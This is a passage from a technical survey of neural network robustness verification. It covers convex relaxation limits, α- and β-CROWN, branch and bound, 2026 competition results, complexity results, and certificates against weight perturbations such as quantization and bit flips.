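CROWN encloses an unstable ReLU between one lower line and one upper line. The triangle relaxation keeps both natural lower lines:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. Minimizing the margin under these constraints for all neurons together is a linear program. If the program uses the tightest pre-activation bounds that this kind of relaxation can give, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own pre-activation, can obtain a better bound.

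In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Hadi Salman and colleagues named this limit and measured how much it matters. They also considered methods that start from the original, unrelaxed problem and attach a multiplier to each of its equations. They proved that, for ReLU and most other common activations, the best bound these methods can reach is this same limit.

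The bound in the running example is already at this limit. The triangle relaxation and CROWN use the same upper lines, and an upper bound on h₁ + h₂ depends only on those lines, so the linear program also gives g ≤ 3.

Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for the lower and the upper bound of every hidden neuron, then one for every margin. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast bound, with attacks, and with an exact integer programming solver limited to one hour. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The figures are limits on the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

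| Training | ε | Proven lower limit (counterexamples) | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, best single-neuron relaxation | Upper limit, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, solving the relaxation perfectly lowered the upper limit on error by about 10 percentage points. The exact solver could lower it by at least another 27 points. The bottom row differs because that network's training had already made it easy to verify.

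The group also compared certified radii on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for networks without certified training, the smallest perturbation that an attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Weak attacks may account for part of this difference.

In the example, the triangle is loose because it covers all values of z₁ in [−2, 2], even though a given x₁ allows only some of them. At x₁ = 1, z₁ = 1 + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU needs no relaxation there.

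*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) removes this loss by relaxing each neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of its pre-activation. On the square, the first neuron satisfies h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. When the neuron is on, this becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + x₂, and when it is off, 0 ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives g ≤ 2, the exact maximum. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the paper's algorithm searches for useful ones and adds only those. On standard test networks, the fast version of the algorithm verified more inputs than the best possible triangle-based method.

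Relaxing groups of neurons jointly can tighten the bound further, but unless P = NP, any fixed limit on group size leaves a gap on some networks. If each group contains at most k neurons, with k fixed, the joint constraints fit into a linear program of polynomial size, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the resulting bound were always exact, this would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. A joint relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but finding it is no easier than the original verification problem.

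### Optimizing the slopes

Choosing better lower lines tightens the bound with the least extra computation. CROWN's area rule sets each slope α separately, although the best value depends on the rest of the network. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which treats all the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes the bound, takes its gradient with respect to every α, moves each α in the direction that tightens the bound, and returns any value that leaves [0, 1] to that range. Every α in that range gives a sound bound, so the program can stop after any number of steps.

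In the running example, the lower bound on g is −2·max(α₁, α₂). Gradient steps from CROWN's starting point, where both slopes are 1, reduce the larger slope until both reach zero. The bound rises from −2 at the start to −1 when both slopes are 1/2, and to 0, the true minimum, when both are zero.

With the pre-activation bounds held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the triangle's linear program. In practice, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that takes its pre-activation bounds from a faster method, because α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes used to compute its own pre-activation bounds. The single-neuron limit still applies. The upper bound on g uses only upper lines, which have no free slope, so α-CROWN still returns −0.5 for c = 2.5.

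### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound overcomes the limit by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. For a ReLU network, the usual split fixes one unstable neuron as on in one case and off in the other, which removes that neuron's contribution to the gap. If every case has a positive bound, the original property holds. If a case has a negative bound, the verifier splits it again or finds a counterexample.

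For c = 2.5, three cases are enough:

- z₁ ≤ 0. The first neuron outputs 0. The upper line for the second gives a margin of at least 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least 0.5.
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. Both neurons pass their inputs through, so the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, again at least 0.5.
- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. The margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, at least 0.5.

The smallest of the three bounds equals the true minimum, so the gap is zero. Splitting only the first neuron would not have been enough, because with z₁ ≥ 0 and the second neuron still relaxed, the bound at (1, 1) is −0.5.

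A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the square along x₂ = 0 lowers the upper bound on g from 3 to about 2.67 on each half. Cutting each half again along x₁ = 0 lowers the overall bound to 2.5, which leaves a margin of zero, still not enough for a proof. Further splitting tightens the relaxations enough to complete the proof. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in the control problems that Li and colleagues describe, where a GPU can process tens of thousands of regions at once. It works badly for images, because halving the range of one pixel among thousands changes the bound very little.

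Before α-CROWN, most branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run in parallel. Xu, Zhang and colleagues replaced most of these programs with optimized linear bounds on a GPU. Their verifier was around 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programs and up to three times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the obvious way of combining the two techniques can leave the search incomplete, even after every neuron is fixed and the network is linear in each case. Plain CROWN minimizes over all of S, including points that violate the choices defining the case, and some combinations of choices describe no point at all. For instance, z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 together imply x₁ ≤ 0, so a third neuron that is on only when x₁ ≥ 0.1 cannot be on as well. Plain CROWN may return a negative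 bound for this empty case, and no neurons are left to split. The researchers therefore check such cases with a linear program, but only when necessary.

#### Multipliers for the split constraints

β-CROWN (2021) builds the choices into the bound itself. To see how, take a rival class with the score h₁ + h₂ + x₂ and the case z₁ ≤ 0. The upper line for h₂ gives

score ≤ x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1,

which reaches 2 at (1, 1). But z₁ = 2 at that point, so it does not belong to the case. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the quantity −βz₁ is never negative when z₁ ≤ 0, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true. With β = 1/2 it cancels both x₁/2 and x₂/2, and the bound falls to 1, the exact maximum for this case.

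Each split neuron gets its own multiplier, and the program optimizes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps. The multipliers can also reveal contradictory choices. In the empty case above, adding −tz₁ − tz₂ + 2t(x₁ − 0.1) to an upper bound keeps it valid for any t ≥ 0. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the added terms equal −0.2t. Increasing t therefore lowers the bound on the rival's score without limit, which shows that the case contains no points.

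#### The size of the search

The number of cases depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first. Verifiers commonly estimate how much each split would raise the bound and pick the neuron with the highest estimate. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the searches of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these techniques. Across five image classifiers, the reported tree sizes range from 163 to 2,535 subproblems, a tiny fraction of all possible on/off combinations.

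Splitting a neuron can occasionally lower the bound, because α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes separately for each subproblem. In Ren and colleagues' measurements, the bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a problem to its subproblem. Because the bound rarely drops along a branch, their program splits several neurons at once and then searches back for the point where the proof first succeeds. This avoids computing many intermediate bounds and cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

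### Cutting planes and smooth activations

A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the running example, one such constraint is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The right-hand side equals x₁ + 1. The function g is convex and equals x₁ + 1 at all four corners of the square, so it cannot exceed x₁ + 1 anywhere inside. Adding the two separate upper lines gives x₁ + 2. The joint constraint therefore reduces the bound on g from 3 to 2, which certifies c = 2.5 without splitting.

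GCP-CROWN (2022) extends bound propagation to constraints of this kind by giving each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for a split. BICCOS (2024) obtains new constraints from the search itself. Let sᵢ be 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off, and suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. The constraint s₂ ≥ s₁ excludes exactly this combination, so adding it to the other subproblems keeps the verifier from checking those inputs again.

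Smooth activations need a different kind of split, because fixing the sign of z does not make tanh or a sine linear. GenBaB (2024) divides the input range of a nonlinear function into shorter intervals and relaxes the function separately on each. If the function's second derivative is at most M in size, the chord over an interval of width w is off by at most Mw²/8, so halving the interval reduces this limit to a quarter. The error never reaches zero, but enough splits make it smaller than any positive margin.

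### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition shows how well these techniques work in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, and the others receive a proportional share. All the tools ran on rented machines that cost the same.

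The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools with 2,344 points and solved 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 solved instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, came third with 1,814 points, and NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from logic solvers, came fourth with 1,726.

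One entry, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without branching or a GPU. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. The table compares the proofs on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 54 |
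| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 120 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The zeros for the transformers and residual networks are partly due to the benchmarks excluding images that plain CROWN can certify. On the malware classifiers, linear bounds without branching were nearly enough.

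Katz and colleagues studied the same collision avoidance networks in 2017, when some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances, including 47 with counterexamples, within a limit of about two minutes per instance.

A smaller network can be harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG16, a full-sized image classifier, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers each, and no pixel may change by more than 1/255, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances open. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the benchmark contains almost no instances with known counterexamples, so a verifier that gives wrong answers may go undetected.

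Exact verification can be slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 5% of them (2,994), and on 14% of the problems from one of the wider networks. The competition included 60 problems from this collection, chosen to contain many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

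Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified, because CROWN and its variants normally keep the weights and coefficient matrices on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from training large models to divide this data among several GPUs. This allows larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

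### Attempts on language models

Language models combine most of the difficulties above. They are deep, their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities together, and the correct next word competes with tens of thousands of others. One response is to make the relaxations adjustable, as α-CROWN does for the ReLU. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for transformers. Its bounds verify many instances that earlier methods could not, and the advantage grows with depth.

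Several groups are trying zonotopes on complete language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies them to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to try to show that the most likely next token stays the same under small perturbations. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. At a radius of 0.002, the success rate was 54% with a factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2. Only the factor of 2 eliminated wrong results in the checks. Because the factor is based on tests, these results are weaker than the certificates described so far, which are proven.

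*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes from CORA, a general verification toolbox, to language models. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, proposed ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values meant for verifying large GPT models.

### Random noise does not remove the hard cases

The NP-hardness proofs use specially built networks, so the hard cases might depend on exact coincidences among the weights. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights would make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponential time on specially designed problems, but it is fast on average after small random noise is added to their numbers.

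Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers an adversary who chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that if randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time, as most computer scientists believe, then no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every original network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

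The proof again turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network, but it needs a wider separation between the two possible answers. In the reduction by Katz and colleagues, a puzzle with a single unsatisfied clause differs from a solvable one by a fixed amount in the output. Small noise in thousands of weights could hide that difference. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs per clause, and its maximum output is exactly

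(m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. A theorem by Johan Håstad states that even telling u = 0 from u ≥ m/10 is NP-hard. The maximum is m/3 in one case and at most 3m/10 in the other. A threshold halfway between them is m/60, or about 0.017m, away from both.

The noise can also shift the output by an amount that grows with m, but an upper bound on this shift averages less than 0.01m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is therefore at most e^(−m/8). Every puzzle in the proof has at least 64 clauses, so this probability is below 0.04%. A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original puzzles quickly, with a small chance of error.

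The theorem concerns the worst network an adversary could choose before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, or that noise can never help a particular verifier.

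## Certificates for perturbed weights

The methods so far kept the weights fixed and let the input vary. A deployed network's weights can also differ from the trained ones, often on purpose. Quantization, for example, stores each weight in a few bits to save memory and energy. If the permitted values are q apart, rounding to the nearest one changes a weight by at most q/2.

Weights can also change in hardware. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists attacks that flip bits in memory and radiation that does the same in aircraft and spacecraft. A flipped bit can change a weight much more than rounding does. In an 8-bit integer weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step, while flipping the highest changes it by 128 steps. Analog chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device, disturb all the weights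 at once. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, attribute these errors to circuit noise, manufacturing variation and drift.

An attacker can prepare a network to fail when somebody compresses it. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, trained an image classifier to ignore a white square in the corner of an image at full precision, but to assign images with the square to a chosen class after compression. Before compression, the network had a clean accuracy of 85.9% and put 10.1% of the marked images in the chosen class, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The researchers then reduced the rank of the last weight matrix from 10 to 8. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, to 85.1%, but the share of marked images assigned to the chosen class rose to 96.2%.

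Perturbed weights also matter in learning theory. Many researchers suspect that a network does better on new data if its training loss stays low throughout a region around the trained weights, and a bound on the loss over all weights in that region can measure this.

### The statement to prove

Let W be the trained weights, x₀ an input with correct class y, and B(W, ε) the set of all weight settings in which no weight has moved by more than ε. The certificate is a proof that

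for all W′ in B(W, ε) and every rival j ≠ y: m_j(x₀; W′) > 0.

Each certificate covers a single input x₀, so each test image needs its own. If 80 of 100 test images have certificates, every network in B(W, ε) classifies at least those 80 correctly. Even the worst network in the set may classify more than 80 correctly, because a faulty chip processes every image with the same W′, and weights that misclassify one of the other 20 images may classify another correctly.

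A box such as B(W, ε) models rounding and analog noise well but bit flips poorly, because a box wide enough to include one flip of a high bit also lets every other weight change by that much. A set in which at most k weights change, each by a large amount, would describe bit flips better.

### One perturbed layer

Suppose only one fully connected layer changes. Since the input is fixed, the values h entering this layer are constants, and its pre-activations z = W′h + b are linear in the unknown weights. Each neuron has its own row of weights, so each pre-activation can move independently by up to ε‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h. For an image whose pixel values add up to 100, changing each first-layer weight by 0.001 can shift every pre-activation by 0.1. The possible values of z form a box, and the later layers take z as their input, so this is an ordinary input-robustness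 problem for a shorter network, which any verifier from the previous section can attempt.

Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), worked out the linear bounds for this case. They used the parallel lines of Fast-Lin and stopped the backward pass at the perturbed layer. If the bound at that point is a·z + d, the weight that connects h_s to z_r has the coefficient a_r·h_s. Concretization then gives

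margin ≥ a·(Wh + b) + d − ε‖a‖₁‖h‖₁.

In the running example, the two hidden neurons output 1.5 and 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5), and both output weights are 1, so g = 2. With c = 2.5, the margin is 0.5. If the four hidden weights may each change by up to 0.1, each pre-activation changes by at most 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so both neurons stay on and g is at most 2.3. If only the two output weights may each change by up to 0.1, g is at most 2.2. Both bounds are below 2.5, so neither change can alter the prediction.

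### Two perturbed layers multiply unknowns

The prediction can change when both changes are allowed together. The hidden values can then reach 1.65 and 0.65 while both output weights reach 1.1, so g can be 1.1 × 2.3 = 2.53 and the margin −0.03. Adding the separate effects, 0.3 and 0.2, would give g = 2.5 and a margin of exactly zero. The other 0.03 comes from multiplying the two changes. Once an earlier layer varies, each later layer that also varies multiplies unknown hidden values by unknown weights, so the problem is no longer linear even if every ReLU stays on.

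Linear relaxation can still handle a product. For h in [l_h, u_h] and w in [l_w, u_w], the four McCormick planes are

hw ≥ l_w·h + l_h·w − l_h·l_w,

hw ≥ u_w·h + u_h·w − u_h·u_w,

hw ≤ u_w·h + l_h·w − l_h·u_w,

hw ≤ l_w·h + u_h·w − u_h·l_w.

The first is the product rule from the section on computational graphs, and the others follow in the same way from the other corners of the rectangle.

Let h and w both lie in [0.5, 1.5], so that hw ranges from 0.25 to 2.25. The first lower plane, 0.5h + 0.5w − 0.25, has a minimum of 0.25, so the lower bound is exact for this product alone. At the centre, where h = w = 1, the true product is 1, but this plane and the second lower plane, 1.5h + 1.5w − 2.25, both equal 0.75, and both upper planes equal 1.25.

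This slack matters when the network combines the product with other terms in h and w. The function hw − h − w has a minimum of −1.25 on the square, but either lower plane alone gives a lower bound of only −1.75. Averaging the two planes gives hw ≥ h + w − 1.25, which raises the bound to −1.25. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is valid, so a program can tune the average by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of its ReLU bounds.

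The better of the two lower planes is never off by more than the product of the two half-widths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With half-widths of 0.05, the limit falls to 0.0025. Small perturbations therefore make each product almost linear, but a layer can contain thousands of products whose errors add up.

Xu and colleagues relax the product wherever perturbed weights meet perturbed values. Weng and colleagues took a simpler route, using linear bounds up to the second perturbed layer and intervals from there on. If the values entering that layer have centre μ and radius r, its outputs lie within

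|W|r + ε‖μ‖₁ + ε‖r‖₁

of Wμ + b. In the example the three terms are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.03, which again gives 2.53. (The paper's formula for the lower end has a plus sign before one of the ε terms. It should be a minus, since otherwise the bound would be too high.)

### How errors compound with depth

A chain of ten neurons, each only multiplying its input by one weight, shows the effect of depth. If every weight is within 10% of 1, the product of all ten lies between 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. Actual weight settings reach both ends, so this spread is not caused by relaxation. However, the product reaches an end only when all ten weights are off by the full 10% in the same direction. If the errors are independent and uniform between −10% and 10%, the product stays within 20% of 1 about 73% of the time.

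*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for this growth across a whole network. A perturbed layer shifts each of its pre-activations by at most ε‖h‖₁. A ReLU never enlarges a shift, and each later layer multiplies the largest shift by at most its largest row sum, where a row sum is the sum of the absolute weights entering one neuron. The margin between two classes then shifts by at most the largest shift reaching the output layer times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. For several perturbed layers, the method adds one such term per layer and computes each layer's incoming values under the worst-case perturbation of the earlier weights.

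This bound takes less computation than a backward pass, and in the running example it is exact. In a deep network it is usually much looser, because taking absolute values ignores all cancellation between positive and negative weights. The bound is simple, so it is easy to use as a penalty during training. Tsai and colleagues trained four-layer MNIST networks this way and attacked the weights with 200 gradient steps. Averaged over attack sizes, the best of these networks was about twice as accurate under attack as an ordinarily trained one.

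Linear bounds also loosen quickly with depth. Weng and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time in ten-layer networks and compared the certified radius with the size of a known attack. The attack changes the predicted labels of chosen images without changing those of other images.

| Perturbed layer | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
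| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

No ReLU follows the tenth layer, so its certificate involves no relaxation, and the ninefold gap between its two MNIST figures probably reflects the attack's harder task. At the seventh layer, the gap is 21,000-fold. Between the tenth layer and the seventh, the attack size falls by less than half while the certified radius falls about 4,000-fold, so most of the increase in the gap is likely due to looseness in the bound.

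The radii were still useful for guiding quantization. The researchers required each quantized weight to stay within a typical certified radius of its original value, which raised the test accuracy of quantized eight-layer networks by around 10 percentage points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For a six-layer network at 6 bits, accuracy was 83.4% when the limit was the smallest radius among the sample images and 76.1% when it was ten times the largest. This does not certify the quantized networks, because a typical radius is too large for many images and each radius holds only when a single layer changes, while quantization changes every layer.

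### Why exact answers are harder than before

If every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, a network with fixed weights is a linear map, and verifying it is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Wurm proved in September 2026 that when the weights of such a network may vary, deciding whether some permitted weights and input produce an output in a given unsafe region is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and many researchers expect it to be larger.

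The proof starts from a problem already known to be complete for the class, in which every variable lies between 1/2 and 2 and every equation has the form a + b = c or ab = 1. It encodes the equations as a network with one input, fixed at 1. Each variable becomes the weight on an edge from this input, so a neuron's output equals the variable. For each equation ab = 1, the construction adds a new weight q and uses it on two edges. One multiplies the output of the neuron for a by q, and the other copies q to an output. The unsafe region consists of outputs where the copy equals b and the product equals 1. Equations of the form a + b = c need no new weights because they are already linear conditions on the outputs. The unsafe region is reachable exactly when the equations have a solution.

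The equations ab = 1 and a + a = b have only one solution in the range, a = 1/√2 and b = √2, so the unsafe output occurs at a single setting of irrational weights. If the weights are instead fixed rational numbers, a ReLU network that violates a linear specification does so at some input whose coordinates are fractions short enough for a program to write down and check, so the fixed-weight question belongs to NP.

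The result holds even when the permitted range of each weight shrinks as any fixed power of the number of weights, so tolerances this small do not make the problem easier. It also holds when the input is fixed at one point, as in the certificates above. For ReLU networks, proving that all permitted weights are safe is complete for the matching "for all" complexity class. Soltanalian's theorem, by contrast, concerned networks that receive random noise once, before ordinary input verification.

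The proof relies on the network using some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. The complexity is still open for networks that use each weight only once, and for a fault in a single weight.

Many complete verifiers use linear constraints combined with binary choices. Wurm's theorem implies that no such encoding of polynomial size can cover uncertain weights in general, unless NP equals the larger class. The theorem does not affect sound but incomplete bounds such as the McCormick planes. A verifier can split the weight ranges to reduce error. Halving both ranges in a product cuts the error limit to a quarter, but with millions of weights a single split achieves very little. Wurm notes that current protection against memory faults relies on redundancy and error-correcting codes.

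### The smallest harmful change

Instead of fixing ε and asking for a proof, one can ask how small a harmful weight change can be. In the running example, suppose that only the two output weights may change. They must raise g by 0.5 to bring the margin to zero. The shortest such change, by straight-line distance, is parallel to the hidden values (1.5, 0.5):

Δv = 0.5·(1.5, 0.5)/(1.5² + 0.5²) = (0.3, 0.1).

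Its length is about 0.32, and any shorter change leaves the prediction intact.

Evans and Tanner extend this calculation to earlier layers. Given a target set of scores, they invert the later layers to find the pre-activations that would produce it, then compute the smallest weight change that yields those pre-activations. The later layers must be invertible near the values in question, which holds for some activations but often fails for the ReLU. The formula alone does not give a safe radius against every misclassification, because another set of scores in which the rival wins might need a smaller weight change.

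In a test on a five-layer network with an invertible activation, the theoretical minimum length of a weight change that flips the class was 0.105 for the fifth layer, and gradient training found one of length 0.112. For the first layer, the figures were 0.421 and 0.566. No successful change in the experiment was shorter than its theoretical minimum.

For changes in several layers, Evans and Tanner use a Lipschitz bound. If the scores move by at most L times the length of the weight change, the class can flip only when

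margin ≤ √2·L·‖Δθ‖₂,

where Δθ collects the changes to all the weights. They applied this to pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, in a classifier with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image the margin was 2.55. At 10% pruning the right-hand side was 1.61, which rules out a flip. At 11% it was 5.40, and the actual flip came at 17%.

The 10% threshold is an estimate, not a certificate, because the researchers computed L from the slope of the scores at particular weights, while a proof needs a limit on the slope everywhere along the path from the old weights to the new ones. They made similar estimates for the language model Phi-2, reducing its weight matrices from their full rank of 2,560. On the samples they considered, the Lipschitz estimate indicated safety down to a rank of about 2,100, and a local linear approximation down to about 1,900.

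### Certified flatness of the training loss

Xu and colleagues used weight bounds for a different purpose, to train networks whose loss is provably low around the final weights. Their program computes a number C such that

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≤ L(θ₀) + C for all ‖Δθ‖₂ ≤ ε,

where L is the training loss and θ₀ the current weights. Training then minimizes the whole right-hand side. The loss cannot be negative, so if the right-hand side is close to zero, the loss is nearly constant throughout the ball.

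The network had three layers, with 64, 64 and 10 neurons. To make overfitting likely, the researchers trained it on only 10% or 1% of MNIST or FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and tested it on the full test sets. Each gradient step used 1%, 10% or all of the available training images. Large batches matter here because earlier work had linked them to sharper minima and worse results on new data.

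The table gives the certified limit on how much the loss can rise when each layer's weights move by up to 1% of their norm. The figure before each arrow is for ordinary training, and the one after it is for flat training.

| Training data | Batches of 1% | Batches of 10% | All images in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 2.79 → 0.97 | 3.45 → 1.12 | 4.55 → 1.83 |
| MNIST, 1% | 2.96 → 1.10 | 3.85 → 0.95 | 4.77 → 1.44 |
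| FashionMNIST, 10% | 7.89 → 2.49 | 7.95 → 1.81 | 9.60 → 1.94 |
| FashionMNIST, 1% | 7.86 → 2.52 | 6.43 → 1.79 | 9.55 → 1.98 |

Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The bounds for ordinary training therefore do not rule out that a 1% change to the weights makes the network worse than guessing. Flat training lowers the bounds by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.9, but the lowest, 0.95, is still far from zero. Because these are upper bounds, part of the improvement may come from weights that are easier to bound rather than from a flatter loss.

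The flat networks also tended to be more accurate on the test sets, especially with very large batches. Xu and colleagues regard this as some evidence that flat minima generalize better, but they cannot rule out that side effects of the new objective caused the gain. Penalizing the bound also restrains the weights in other ways, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those restraints from the effect of flatness.

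Jacobson and colleagues studied flatness without certificates, by adding random noise to the weights of a trained network and measuring its accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 79.3% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100 at a noise level of 0.05, relative to the largest weights. Training with noise of 0.06 raised accuracy at that test noise level to 71.0%. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which takes one gradient step toward higher loss and trains the network at the resulting weights. The loss at those weights is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, like the loss found by an attack, whereas Xu and colleagues compute an upper bound. Sharpness-aware minimization gave better accuracy than any noise training when the test noise was weak. With strong perturbations, it trained the network poorly because the gradients at the perturbed weights became too small.

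## What a worst-case bound implies about the average

The noise experiments measured how networks perform with typical weight errors, while the flatness certificates bounded the loss at the worst weights in a region. The two kinds of result are related because a certified lower bound on the margin, for perturbed inputs or weights, is also a lower bound on the average margin under any distribution that only produces points in the perturbation set S. The average can be far higher than the bound, so a failed certificate is weak evidence about the average.

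### Where the worst case enters

The bound is worst-case at three points. The most obvious is the specification, which requires a positive margin for all x in S.

The relaxations are worst-case too. The upper line for a ReLU must lie on or above the graph at every value between l and u, so its errors all have the same sign. In the running example both upper lines are z/2 + 1, which exceeds the ReLU by 1 − |z|/2. Over the two neurons the excess adds up to

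2 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|),

which is at least 1 everywhere on the square. CROWN cannot assume that an error at one neuron will offset an error at another.

An estimate of the average has no such restriction. The line z/2 + 1/3 is too high for some z and too low for others, but its errors average to zero under uniform inputs. Using it for both neurons gives the estimate x₁ + 2/3, which has the same average as g. At (1, 0), however, the estimate is about 1.67 while g is 2, so it is not a valid upper bound.

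Finally, concretization keeps only the lowest value of the linear bound. With c = 2.5, the linear bound on the margin is 0.5 − x₁, and its lowest value is −0.5, at the right edge of the square. CROWN also concretizes the range of every hidden neuron in the second and later layers, even though different neurons may reach their limits at different inputs.

### From the bound to the mean

Let L be the certified lower bound on the margin m, and let D be a distribution of inputs. The argument has four premises:

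1. L is at most the true minimum of m over S, because the bound is sound.
2. The true minimum is at most m(x) for every x in S, by definition.
3. D puts all its probability on S.
4. If a constant is at most m(x) for every x that can occur, it is at most the average of m(x).

It follows that

L ≤ min m(x) over S ≤ mean of m(x) under D.

The proof uses nothing else about D, so the noise may be lopsided and the errors in different pixels may depend on each other. If L is positive for every rival class, the probability of a misclassification under D is zero.

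The true minimum is the best lower bound on the mean that holds for every distribution on S. No distribution on S has a mean below it, and a distribution that always produces the worst input has a mean equal to it.

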